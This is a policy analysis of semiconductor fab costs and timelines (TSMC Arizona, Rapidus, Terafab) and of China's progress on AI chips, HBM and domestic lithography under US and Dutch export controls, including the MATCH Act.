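### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC had the experience that Rapidus lacked, but its first fab in Arizona still took more than four years from announcement to production. In May 2020 it announced plans to spend $12 billion by 2029 on a 5 nm fab that would process 20,000 wafers a month, employ 1,600 people and open in 2024. In 2023 it delayed the opening to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers in the United States who knew how to install the machines, and it brought in specialists from Taiwan. The fab, which TSMC had upgraded to 4 nm, started production at the end of 2024. It reached large-scale output only in 2025, according to Xataka's *De las dos opciones que TSMC maneja para abrir su nuevo campus*.

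In 2024 TSMC's Arizona site had about 2,200 employees, around half of them from Taiwan. TSMC also sent American recruits to its fab in Tainan, many for a year or more, before they started work in Phoenix. Early yields in Arizona were about as good as those at comparable fabs in Taiwan.

The second Arizona fab is going faster. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) says equipment will be moved in during the fourth quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* puts volume production at 3 nm in the third quarter of 2027, less than a year later. The first fab took about two years to get from moving in equipment to volume production, and Rapidus will take almost three if it keeps to its schedule. All of them could buy the same machines, so experience probably explains much of the difference. However, the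 comparison slightly favors TSMC, because it has made 3 nm chips in Taiwan since 2022, while Rapidus is still developing its process.

TSMC's commitment in the United States has grown to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). That covers many fabs as well as packaging plants, so an earlier version of the plan gives a better estimate of the cost of one fab. In 2024, TSMC expected to spend $65 billion on three fabs, or about $22 billion each. Its latest application, for a site in Texas, is for a similar amount, with $8.6 billion for buildings and other property and $14 billion for tools and equipment. Construction would start in 2027, commercial operations in 2031 and full operations in 2032. TSMC, the world's most experienced chipmaker, hasn't committed to the site but considers these dates realistic for a new location.

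Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2 nm fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion, or $1.25 million to $1.75 million per wafer of monthly capacity. The Rapidus plan falls within that range. Older nodes cost less. TSMC's original Arizona plan, for the 5 nm process family that produces the H100, came to $0.6 million per wafer of monthly capacity. At that price, a fab for 10,000 wafers a month would cost about $6 billion. This figure is optimistic because it uses 2020 prices, assumes EUV machines and comes from a plan that TSMC later had to revise.

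### The companies that gave up

Around 2001, about two dozen companies could make the most advanced logic chips of the day. By August 2018, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still trying, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry with an owner in Abu Dhabi, had just stopped developing 7 nm chips, and UMC of Taiwan decided at about the same time not to go below 12 nm.

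GlobalFoundries came close to a 7 nm process without EUV. It began developing one around 2016, using researchers it had gained by buying IBM's chip business in 2015. The first version used multipatterning instead of EUV, and a later version was to use EUV. In October 2017, the company was installing the first of two EUV machines, and executives expected at least limited production by the end of 2018. The company instead put the programme "on hold indefinitely" (GlobalFoundries, 2018).

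GlobalFoundries abandoned 7 nm for commercial reasons. Jones (2018) reports in *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Pivot Explained* that the company needed another $3 billion to reach 12,000 wafers a month and could raise only half of that from its own cash flow. Many of its customers never intended to move to 7 nm, and those that did wanted more chips than it could make. Its chief technology officer, Gary Patton, told Moore in *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the "Bleeding Edge"* that research costs were rising while the number of leading-edge customers was falling.

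None of this would stop a government that wanted the chips for itself, and many states could find $3 billion. A government would also have less need for scale, since Jones calculates that wafers from a fab making 15,000 a month cost only several hundred dollars more each to make than wafers from a much larger fab.

GlobalFoundries' exit is therefore weak evidence that 7 nm is too technically difficult for others. Every account Jones heard was that development was going well. But the company never made 7 nm chips in volume, so we don't know what yield it would have achieved, and the $3 billion was only for expanding an existing fab. The company was also an established manufacturer with roughly 18,000 employees (AIwire, *GlobalFoundries Drops 7nm Development Program*, 2018). Intel's trouble at the time is better evidence of technical difficulty. Its 10 nm process, roughly equivalent to other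 companies' 7 nm, was delayed until 2019, five years after its previous node, even though Intel had plenty of money and decades of experience.

### Terafab

The largest new entrant of 2026 is Terafab, a project of Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) confirms a first phase of more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs, with logic, memory and advanced packaging in a single facility. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that construction began in October and cites planning documents with figures from $55 billion up to $119 billion.

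L'Identità's *Terafab da 119 miliardi di dollari, la mega-fabbrica di chip* reports that the companies behind Terafab expect their first EUV machine by the middle of 2027 and volume production in the third quarter of 2028. That leaves little more than a year between the two, a stage that took TSMC two years at its first Arizona fab. None of Musk's companies has ever run a chip fab. Intel has joined as a partner, which should help, but Musk insists that his own companies will build and operate the fab. TSMC is considering some form of cooperation, though its chairman, C. C. Wei, says TSMC should run any fab involved (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab*, 2026).

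Terafab has only started construction. If it makes chips in volume by the end of 2028, it will show that a newcomer with enough money and one experienced partner can do in about two years what has taken others four or more.

The table compares these projects. Dates and amounts are plans unless the project has already reached that stage.

| Project | Capital | Staff | From decision to volume output |
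|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, 2 nm, 25,000 wafers a month | About $36 billion, including research | Roughly 1,000 so far | 2022 to 2027–28, over 5 years; AI chips later |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab, 4 nm, 20,000 wafers a month | $12 billion in the first plan; about $22 billion per fab in the 2024 plan | About 2,200 in 2024 | 2020 to 2024–25, over 4 years |
| TSMC's proposed Texas site, 2 nm or better | $22.6 billion | – | 2026 to 2031, about 5 years |
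| GlobalFoundries, 7 nm, 12,000 wafers a month | $3 billion on top of earlier spending | Part of a company of 18,000 | Started about 2016, stopped in 2018 |
| Terafab, first phase | Over $16.8 billion | 3,000 | 2026 to 2028, about 2 years |

### What a pilot line costs

A commercial fab needs several machines of most types so that it can run around the clock and keep going when one breaks down. A pilot line needs only enough machines to take a wafer through the whole process. Companies and research institutes use pilot lines to develop processes, so they can accept slow production and mostly defective chips. An actor that wanted a modest number of AI chips at any price might settle for a similar line.

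Imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, is setting up a pilot line called NanoIC for processes beyond 2 nm. The line has a budget of €2.5 billion, with €1.4 billion from public bodies and the rest from companies. In 2023, New York State and a group of companies announced a $10 billion research partnership in Albany, where IBM made its 2 nm test chip. The state's share was $1 billion, for a new building and one of ASML's newest EUV machines.

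Both projects build on clean rooms, equipment and staff that already existed. Imec alone employs about 6,000 people and has yearly revenue of more than €1 billion, so a newcomer could not build the same thing for €2.5 billion. Rapidus is a better guide to the cost of starting from nothing. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2025 Financials Unveiled* (2026) reports assets of ¥749.5 billion (about $4.7 billion) for 2025, when the company had little besides its pilot line. The figure is rough because it includes a building large enough for volume production and may leave out equipment that the state paid for and still owns.

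A pilot line at the most advanced node therefore seems to cost a few billion dollars, compared with $20 billion or more for a commercial fab. A line for 7 nm chips without EUV should cost less, if someone will sell the machines.

A line that processes few wafers costs less, but it makes the causes of defects harder to identify, because engineers find them by comparing large numbers of failed chips. Accepting a low yield doesn't fully solve this problem. One cache of an H100 holds 50 megabytes of SRAM, or about 400 million cells. Spare cells can replace a few bad ones, but a process that can't make SRAM reliably at all won't produce any working AI processors.

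### Why a licence is not enough

A process recipe lists the temperature, gas flow, duration and other settings for each step. Those settings work on the machines they were written for. Another machine of the same model will behave slightly differently, and a small change at one step can cause a fault that appears only weeks later, when the wafer reaches electrical testing. Someone then has to work out which step caused it. An experienced engineer may recognise the fault from the pattern of dead chips on the wafer, or remember a similar one from years before, but little of this knowledge is written in the recipe.

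The 2 nm transistor shows what adapting a recipe involves. Its current flows through a stack of thin silicon sheets, which the fab grows with layers of silicon-germanium between them. An etch then has to remove the silicon-germanium without harming the silicon. If it stops too early, unwanted material remains between the sheets, and if it runs too long, the sheets become thinner or rougher. IBM can tell Rapidus what worked in Albany, but Rapidus still has to find the right settings for its own machines and keep them right on every wafer.

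Chipmakers have trouble reproducing a process even when they move it between their own fabs. Intel's yields used to drop after such moves for reasons its engineers couldn't identify. Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new fab duplicated the old one down to details such as pipe length, because nobody knew for certain which details mattered.

The cases here fit this explanation. TSMC staffed its Arizona fab with about a thousand people from Taiwan and soon had good yields. GlobalFoundries fell behind on its own 14 nm process, licensed Samsung's and had it running in 2014, but it was already a large manufacturer with engineers who could adapt the process. Rapidus had a licence from IBM, training in Albany and veterans whose experience was with much older processes. IBM also had less experience of volume production to pass on than Samsung or TSMC, because it gave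 up its fabs in 2015 and has never made 2 nm chips in volume.

This evidence is imperfect because Rapidus chose a harder node than TSMC did in Arizona and added an unfamiliar system for moving wafers around the fab, which may have contributed to its dust problem. Without these choices it might have had working memory by now. An excluded actor could also aim lower, at 7 nm or 5 nm, where many more engineers have relevant experience, and try to hire some of them, as SMIC did. But it would have no licence and no place for its staff to train alongside people who already make such chips. TSMC's American recruits needed a year or more of such training just to run a process that already worked.

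## What China has produced with imported machines

China's chip industry is the closest thing to an experiment in making advanced chips without TSMC and ASML. Since 2019, the United States and its allies have cut Chinese companies off from one supplier after another, and the companies have kept improving their chips. The experiment is imperfect because Chinese fabs kept buying ASML's immersion machines, and for a time Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, also obtained chips made by TSMC. Counts of Chinese AI chips usually combine what Chinese fabs produced with what Chinese companies bought, but only the fabs' own production is evidence about independent fabrication.

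The United States and the Netherlands introduced their controls in stages. In 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. That year the Dutch government also blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and the United States added SMIC to the Entity List that December. In October 2022, the United States barred American companies from equipping or servicing China's advanced fabs. The Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's best immersion machines in 2023, and the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

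### SMIC's 7 nm-class processes

SMIC calls the generations after its 14 nm process N+1, N+2 and N+3. The first outside evidence that it had reached 7 nm came in 2022, when TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had used a 7 nm-class process for a Chinese bitcoin-mining chip. That chip is small and repeats one simple circuit many times. In September 2023, TechInsights opened Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found that SMIC had used N+2 to produce a complete phone processor, which is much harder to make than the mining chip. SMIC had announced neither chip. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind.

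SMIC's N+3 process reached Huawei's phones in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts the density of N+3 at 113 million transistors per mm², half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. TrendForce (2025) relays a claim that N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's 6 nm process, which went into production in 2020. Both estimates are consistent with the wire pitch that Ahmad and Wagner measured, and they put SMIC's lag at the upper end of CEIAS's estimate of three to five years.

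The next improvements look small. Epoch AI expects N+4 to be only 20% denser than N+3. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Dai is presumably referring to limits on yield and cost, since quadruple patterning can in principle print finer lines than N+3 has.

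SMIC's 7 nm lines rely on foreign scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* identifies them as ASML's NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E. The Dutch restrictions don't cover an older ASML model, the NXT:1980Di, which is also good enough for 7 nm, so China can still import it.

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. Hindustan Times cites an unattributed estimate that Chinese fabs had at least 340 by late 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2023. If that is right, over half of them arrived after the Netherlands tightened its rules. IO+ puts Chinese purchases of these machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026. Most of the machines presumably make older chips, since China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips. But a machine that prints 28 nm chips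 can often print 7 nm chips too, and a small advanced fab needs only about a dozen machines.

Other equipment got through in similar ways. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two neighbouring SMIC fabs linked by an automated overhead track that carries wafers. One fab was on the Entity List and made advanced chips, while the other claimed to make only older ones and so could import nearly any tool. SemiAnalysis, the American research firm that published the paper, favours stricter controls, but the satellite pictures and corporate records it used don't depend on that view. It estimated that fabs tied to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. Together, Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT were the world's second-largest buyer after TSMC, and more than half of what they bought came from American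 companies.

### The engineers who brought the experience

SMIC also had people who had done this work at other chipmakers. Its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, led research at TSMC for years and then helped Samsung overtake TSMC at 14 nm. TSMC sued him, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. He joined SMIC in 2017. AI Futures Project credits Liang and the engineers he brought with making SMIC globally important.

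In a December 2020 resignation letter that he did not follow through on, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 nm to a finished 7 nm design process in three years, and that trial production would start in April 2021. He had an obvious interest in making this sound impressive, but the bitcoin-mining chip supports his account, because its maker was apparently shipping it by July 2021.

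Three years is very fast, but Liang joined a company that had been making chips for almost two decades and had already hired heavily from TSMC. SMIC paid TSMC $175 million in 2005, and another $200 million plus shares in 2009, to settle claims that it had taken trade secrets. Rapidus had more advanced machines and a licence from IBM, but no comparable group of people who had recently brought a process of this kind into volume production.

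CXMT followed the same route in memory chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) attributes its rapid progress to strong Chinese engineers, recruits from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, and help from the toolmakers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sold it the machines and also taught it parts of the process. An actor that smuggled the same machines would not get that training.

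### Whose dies are in Huawei's AI chips

Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip contains one large logic die, and the Ascend 910C contains two of the same kind. For a while, most observers took these chips as proof of what SMIC could do. In an October 2024 report on Chinese fabs, SemiAnalysis judged that Huawei had obtained some TSMC wafers, but few compared with SMIC's production.

Later evidence reversed this. TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis had raised its estimate of the number of dies Huawei obtained to more than 2.9 million. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic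 fabs* reports a similar figure, about 3 million, from the analyst Lennart Heim.

The next table combines the estimates of Patel and colleagues for 2024 and 2025 with Epoch AI's for 2026. The die counts for all three years are calculated from the chip numbers. So are the H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, counting a 910C as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 910B as half a 910C, in line with Epoch AI's totals.

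| Year | Ascend chips | Logic dies in them | H100-equivalents | Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | 0.5–0.8 million, from TSMC and SMIC | 0.2–0.3 million | – |
| 2025 | 805,000 | About 1.5 million, many from TSMC | About 0.6 million | 4.5 million chips |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | About 3 million, at least 2.1 million from SMIC | 0.88 million | 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents |

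The Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 contained between 2 million and 2.3 million dies. Even if packaging ruined a fifth of the dies, the 2.9 million from TSMC would have been enough for all of those chips. SMIC certainly made Ascend dies in those years, but nobody has published a reliable split between the two companies, and we can infer almost nothing from the total about how many SMIC made.

The figures for 2026 are better evidence of Chinese production. Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950, has two smaller dies that SMIC makes on N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year, each equivalent to about half an H100, or roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents with logic from a Chinese fab. The other 340,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 are in 910Cs, whose dies may have come from either SMIC or TSMC.

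All of these numbers are uncertain. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of the SemiAnalysis figure. Patel and colleagues consider 200,000 far too low. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 nearly matches theirs, but it takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement is only weak evidence for either estimate. Epoch's estimate for 2026 has somewhat more support, since the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

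Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% if every error in the estimate understates Huawei's share. Huawei's Ascend chips also perform worse in use than their specifications suggest, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers there to help, but it could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

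For a treaty, though, the absolute amount matters more than the share. The largest AI training clusters in October 2024 had about 100,000 chips, according to Patel and colleagues. If each of those chips is treated as an H100, SMIC's dies for the Ascend 950 alone represent more than five times as much computing power in a single year. A company could therefore break most limits on computing that a treaty might set, even if Nvidia produces 25 times as much.

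### How many of SMIC's dies work

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and the figures from outsiders are estimates or assumptions, not measurements. A Hindustan Times article cites unnamed industry insiders who put the yield for advanced chips made with older lithography tools at about 40%, against the usual 80%, but it doesn't specify which chip they meant. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor to illustrate how quickly yield falls as dies get larger. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis mentions 20% in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, but only to argue that Huawei could make millions of Ascends even at that yield.

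A yield figure like 40% means different things for chips of different sizes. This table applies the simple yield model from the engineering analysis to four interpretations of the estimates.

| If the yield is | Phone processor, 137 mm² | Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | Ascend 910C die, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for the phone processor | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| 40% for the 950 die | 73% | 40% | 22% |
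| 40% for the 910C die | 83% | 58% | 40% |
| 40% for the phone processor | 40% | 7% | 1% |

Huawei reduced the area of each logic die from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. Epoch AI thinks this was probably because SMIC's yield on the larger die was too low. A smaller die would make sense under any row of the table, but the change makes the most optimistic row somewhat less likely.

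Poor yields need not limit Huawei's output much. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². If 35% of them work, each wafer gives about 50 good dies. Assuming a fifth are lost in packaging, Huawei would need about 4,500 wafers a month to make its 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At a yield of 7%, it would need about 22,000.

SMIC can probably supply the lower number easily and might manage the higher one. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to increase 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. SMIC also has to use the same capacity to make phone processors and other Chinese designers' AI chips.

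The Chinese state can afford the cost of such yields. Patel and his co-authors argued in 2024 that the subsidies SMIC's advanced fabs need are tiny compared with those China has given to solar panels, steel and electric cars.

### Why memory runs out first

Most analysts think the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than the supply of logic dies from SMIC, limits the number of Ascends. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the logic dies that China's advanced fabs could produce. With Chinese memory alone, they expected about 300,000.

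Until recently, nearly all of Huawei's HBM was foreign. China had acquired about 13 million stacks by the time the American controls took effect, and Samsung had sold it 11.4 million of them directly. Samsung shipped seven million of those in the month between the announcement of the controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stock was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Some HBM has entered China illegally since then. Epoch AI estimates the amount from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors, and calls the result highly speculative.

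Patel and colleagues predicted that the stock would run out by the end of 2025 and that Huawei would then make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million suggests they were wrong about the total. It breaks down by type of memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use no HBM at all. Their memory is probably close to LPDDR, the cheaper kind found in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume.
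- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs use what remained of the foreign stock, along with HBM smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs use HBM smuggled in 2026.

The two estimates almost agree on Chinese HBM. The forecast of the total failed because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, around the memory it could get. The 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the older 910C. Huawei sells it for the stage when an AI model processes its prompt, because slow memory matters less there than when the model generates its answer. An analyst who assumes that every AI chip needs HBM will underestimate an actor that is willing to use worse chips.

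CXMT can make plenty of DRAM but has difficulty turning it into HBM. It could process roughly 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, but only 5,000 of those were going to HBM by the end of that year, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses. To turn DRAM into HBM, a manufacturer has to etch thousands of tiny vertical holes through each die, fill them with metal, grind the wafer thin, and stack and bond the dies. Losses compound with each die in the stack. If each die in a stack of eight has a 95% chance of surviving, only 66% of the stacks will work.

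CXMT has advantages in making HBM that an excluded actor would lack. It stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected to be added to the Entity List but was not. In 2025, Japanese suppliers could still sell it the best equipment for making the vertical connections. Chinese packaging companies are building capacity to stack the memory chips. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

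It is doubtful that CXMT is keeping to that schedule. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei says the memory in its newest chips is its own but has not disclosed who makes it or where. If the memory is made abroad, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is too high.

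Prices also point to a shortage. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) cites a Reuters report that prices of Chinese AI chips rose 20% to 50% within two months in 2026, as designers bought HBM through the grey market. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. In trade talks with the United States, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM, but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues read this as a sign that China, too, considers memory the tighter constraint.

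The shortage will probably ease, but not soon. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with Chinese DRAM capacity at 2 million wafers a month and 30% of it going to HBM, the figure rises to 12 million to 18 million. By then, the performance of SMIC's logic chips would increasingly be the limit. These projections assume that CXMT can keep buying foreign equipment or replace it with equivalent Chinese tools.

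### Spare parts, servicing and the MATCH Act

Chinese fabs still depend on foreign companies after the machines arrive. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that SMIC and CXMT receive large volumes of chemicals and materials that only one foreign supplier makes. Chinese producers hold less than 1% of the Chinese market for DUV photoresists, according to AI Futures Project. Fabs can't stockpile photoresist for long, because most of it spoils within about a year.

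ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service China's advanced fabs, but American toolmakers are not allowed to, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. SMIC has therefore run American etching, deposition and inspection tools for four years without official help from their makers, and its advanced output has grown. This suggests that a large chipmaker can learn to maintain such tools, but gaps in the rules weaken the evidence. Some American companies legally supplied the same fabs from factories in Malaysia and Singapore, without involving American staff, and neighboring unlisted fabs could receive anything barred from the listed ones.

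Scanners may be harder to keep running. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access*, expected a loss of servicing to "inexorably degrade" them despite their owners' efforts to keep them working. In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped, or even inoperable, within six months if Washington used its powers to cut off all equipment and service containing any American technology. They gave no calculation for this, and they were arguing for such powers at the time.

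Others expect China to adapt. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the machines would pass to a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's spending on chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, though they have sold the least in lithography.

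China has shown that a rich state with an established chip industry, experienced leaders and hundreds of imported scanners can reach 7 nm and make hundreds of thousands of AI chips. It has not yet had to do this without new scanners or ASML's engineers, and an actor excluded from the start would never have had either. SMIC kept quiet about its processes but did not hide its fabs, whose locations are well known, and TechInsights identified its 7 nm chips in products that anyone could buy. That method would not detect a fab whose chips never went on sale.

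In April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. The bill also names five companies (SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC), and its original version would have blocked nearly all servicing, spare parts and technical support for the tools they already own. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which Washington could apply its own rules to their companies. Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς* reports that Bernstein's analysts thought the original version could freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level and make maintenance almost impossible.

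The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but it had become much more likely to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. They had also softened the bill to require ASML and other toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than ban such servicing outright as the earlier text did.

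The effect now depends on how often Washington grants that permission. If it usually does, SMIC will lose access to new scanners but keep its old ones in good order. If it usually refuses, SMIC will have to maintain a large stock of ageing machines by itself, which no maker of advanced chips has done before. Outsiders could then track its yearly output of Ascend dies to see how quickly it falls, if at all.

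## What China has built of its own machines

SMIC would depend less on US permission if it could run Chinese lithography machines. China has worked on them for more than two decades. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype. In July 2026, news outlets reported that a company in Shanghai had begun series production of immersion DUV machines. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and there is no public evidence that either machine has made a working chip.

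Headlines about these machines often confuse five stages of development:

1. A light source emits light of the right wavelength.
2. A prototype adds the optics and the moving stages that hold the mask and the wafer, so it can project a pattern.
3. A first working chip proves that the layers line up well enough to form circuits.
4. A qualified machine has passed a chipmaker's own tests of accuracy, speed and defects over thousands of wafers.
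5. In volume production, a fab relies on such machines every day.

The last stage causes the most confusion, because a toolmaker can also start series production before any of its machines has passed a chipmaker's tests. The "mass production" in the July headlines referred to about five machines.

### SMEE's dry machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, sells only dry lithography machines, which project light through air instead of water. Its most advanced product, the SSA600, uses the same 193 nm light as an immersion machine and makes chips at about the 90 nm node. SMEE had a prototype in 2011, but sales never became steady, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026).

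In 2023, SMEE announced the SSA/800, an immersion machine for 28 nm chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* says that no fab deployed it and that a state outlet soon deleted its report of the machine's success. A government contract from December 2025 is probably a better guide to what SMEE can reliably deliver. The contract is for a machine priced at about 110 million yuan ($16 million), with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, six times that of ASML's NXT:1980Fi.

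SMEE's dry machines seem to have reached volume production. In November 2026, the company said that its machines had helped Chinese fabs produce more than 10 million wafers and were in operation over 92% of the time, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in a state newspaper. Nobody independent has confirmed these figures. Even a 7 nm chip has many coarse layers that a dry machine can print, so SMEE could already meet part of an advanced fab's needs. But it is still a small supplier. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* puts its share of the world market for i-line machines, an older type used for coarse layers, at 4%.

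CSIS, an American think tank, also explains why Chinese announcements tend to claim more than the machines can do. Local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's money and recognition, and good news helps them get both. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China may also be trying to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. These motives are a reason to discount what companies say about themselves. They apply less to the Shenzhen prototype, which China kept secret until leaks made it public.

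### The immersion machine from Shanghai

The immersion machine that SMIC is testing comes from Yuliangsheng, a company founded in Shanghai in 2022 as an offshoot of the toolmaker SiCarrier. The Financial Times has reported close technical and business ties between SiCarrier and Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a later Financial Times report that Huawei invests in China's lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into fabs. Huawei is also testing Yuliangsheng's machine on its own production lines.

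Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, says that Huawei is acting as project manager. A new scanner needs thousands of suppliers to work together. It also needs a fab willing to spend production time on an unproven machine, but a fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to do so. China previously had money and scattered suppliers, but no company with enough influence to persuade fabs to take part.

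SMIC began testing the machine in September 2025. The Financial Times compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, which went on sale in 2008. Tom's Hardware thought SMIC had more likely printed its first patterns with it than begun making chips. The plan was to qualify the machine and put it into production lines from 2027.

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people who said a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. The next day, Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, cited a single source who identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna dates from August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital from two state-owned shareholders. The source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng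 and SMEE. Company and recruitment records list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address, which supports part of this claim.

Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, for SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. ASML shipped about 130 immersion machines in 2025 and expected to ship as many in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026). Potkin's source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or overlay error.

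Sources disagree on how many machines Aishengna has delivered. Potkin wrote on 28 July that the customers should receive their first machines later in the year. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said that Aishengna had already delivered all five. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* mentioned reports of only one delivery. At least one machine has therefore probably reached a customer. By early December 2026, no chipmaker had announced that a machine had passed qualification, and Tom's Hardware doubts that fabs will use the machines widely before 2028 or 2029.

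Twenty machines a year could be enough for a government that wants a modest number of AI chips, though they would hardly affect ASML's business. If each machine ran at half the rated speed of an NXT:1980Fi and for only 60% of the time, it would still make about 72,000 exposures a month. The earlier example of a 5 nm fab without EUV needed 700,000 exposures a month for the finest layers of 10,000 wafers, so ten such machines would be enough if their overlay were good enough for quadruple patterning. The overlay of a machine comparable to ASML's 2008 model may well not be, and a fab can't compensate for poor overlay by buying more machines.

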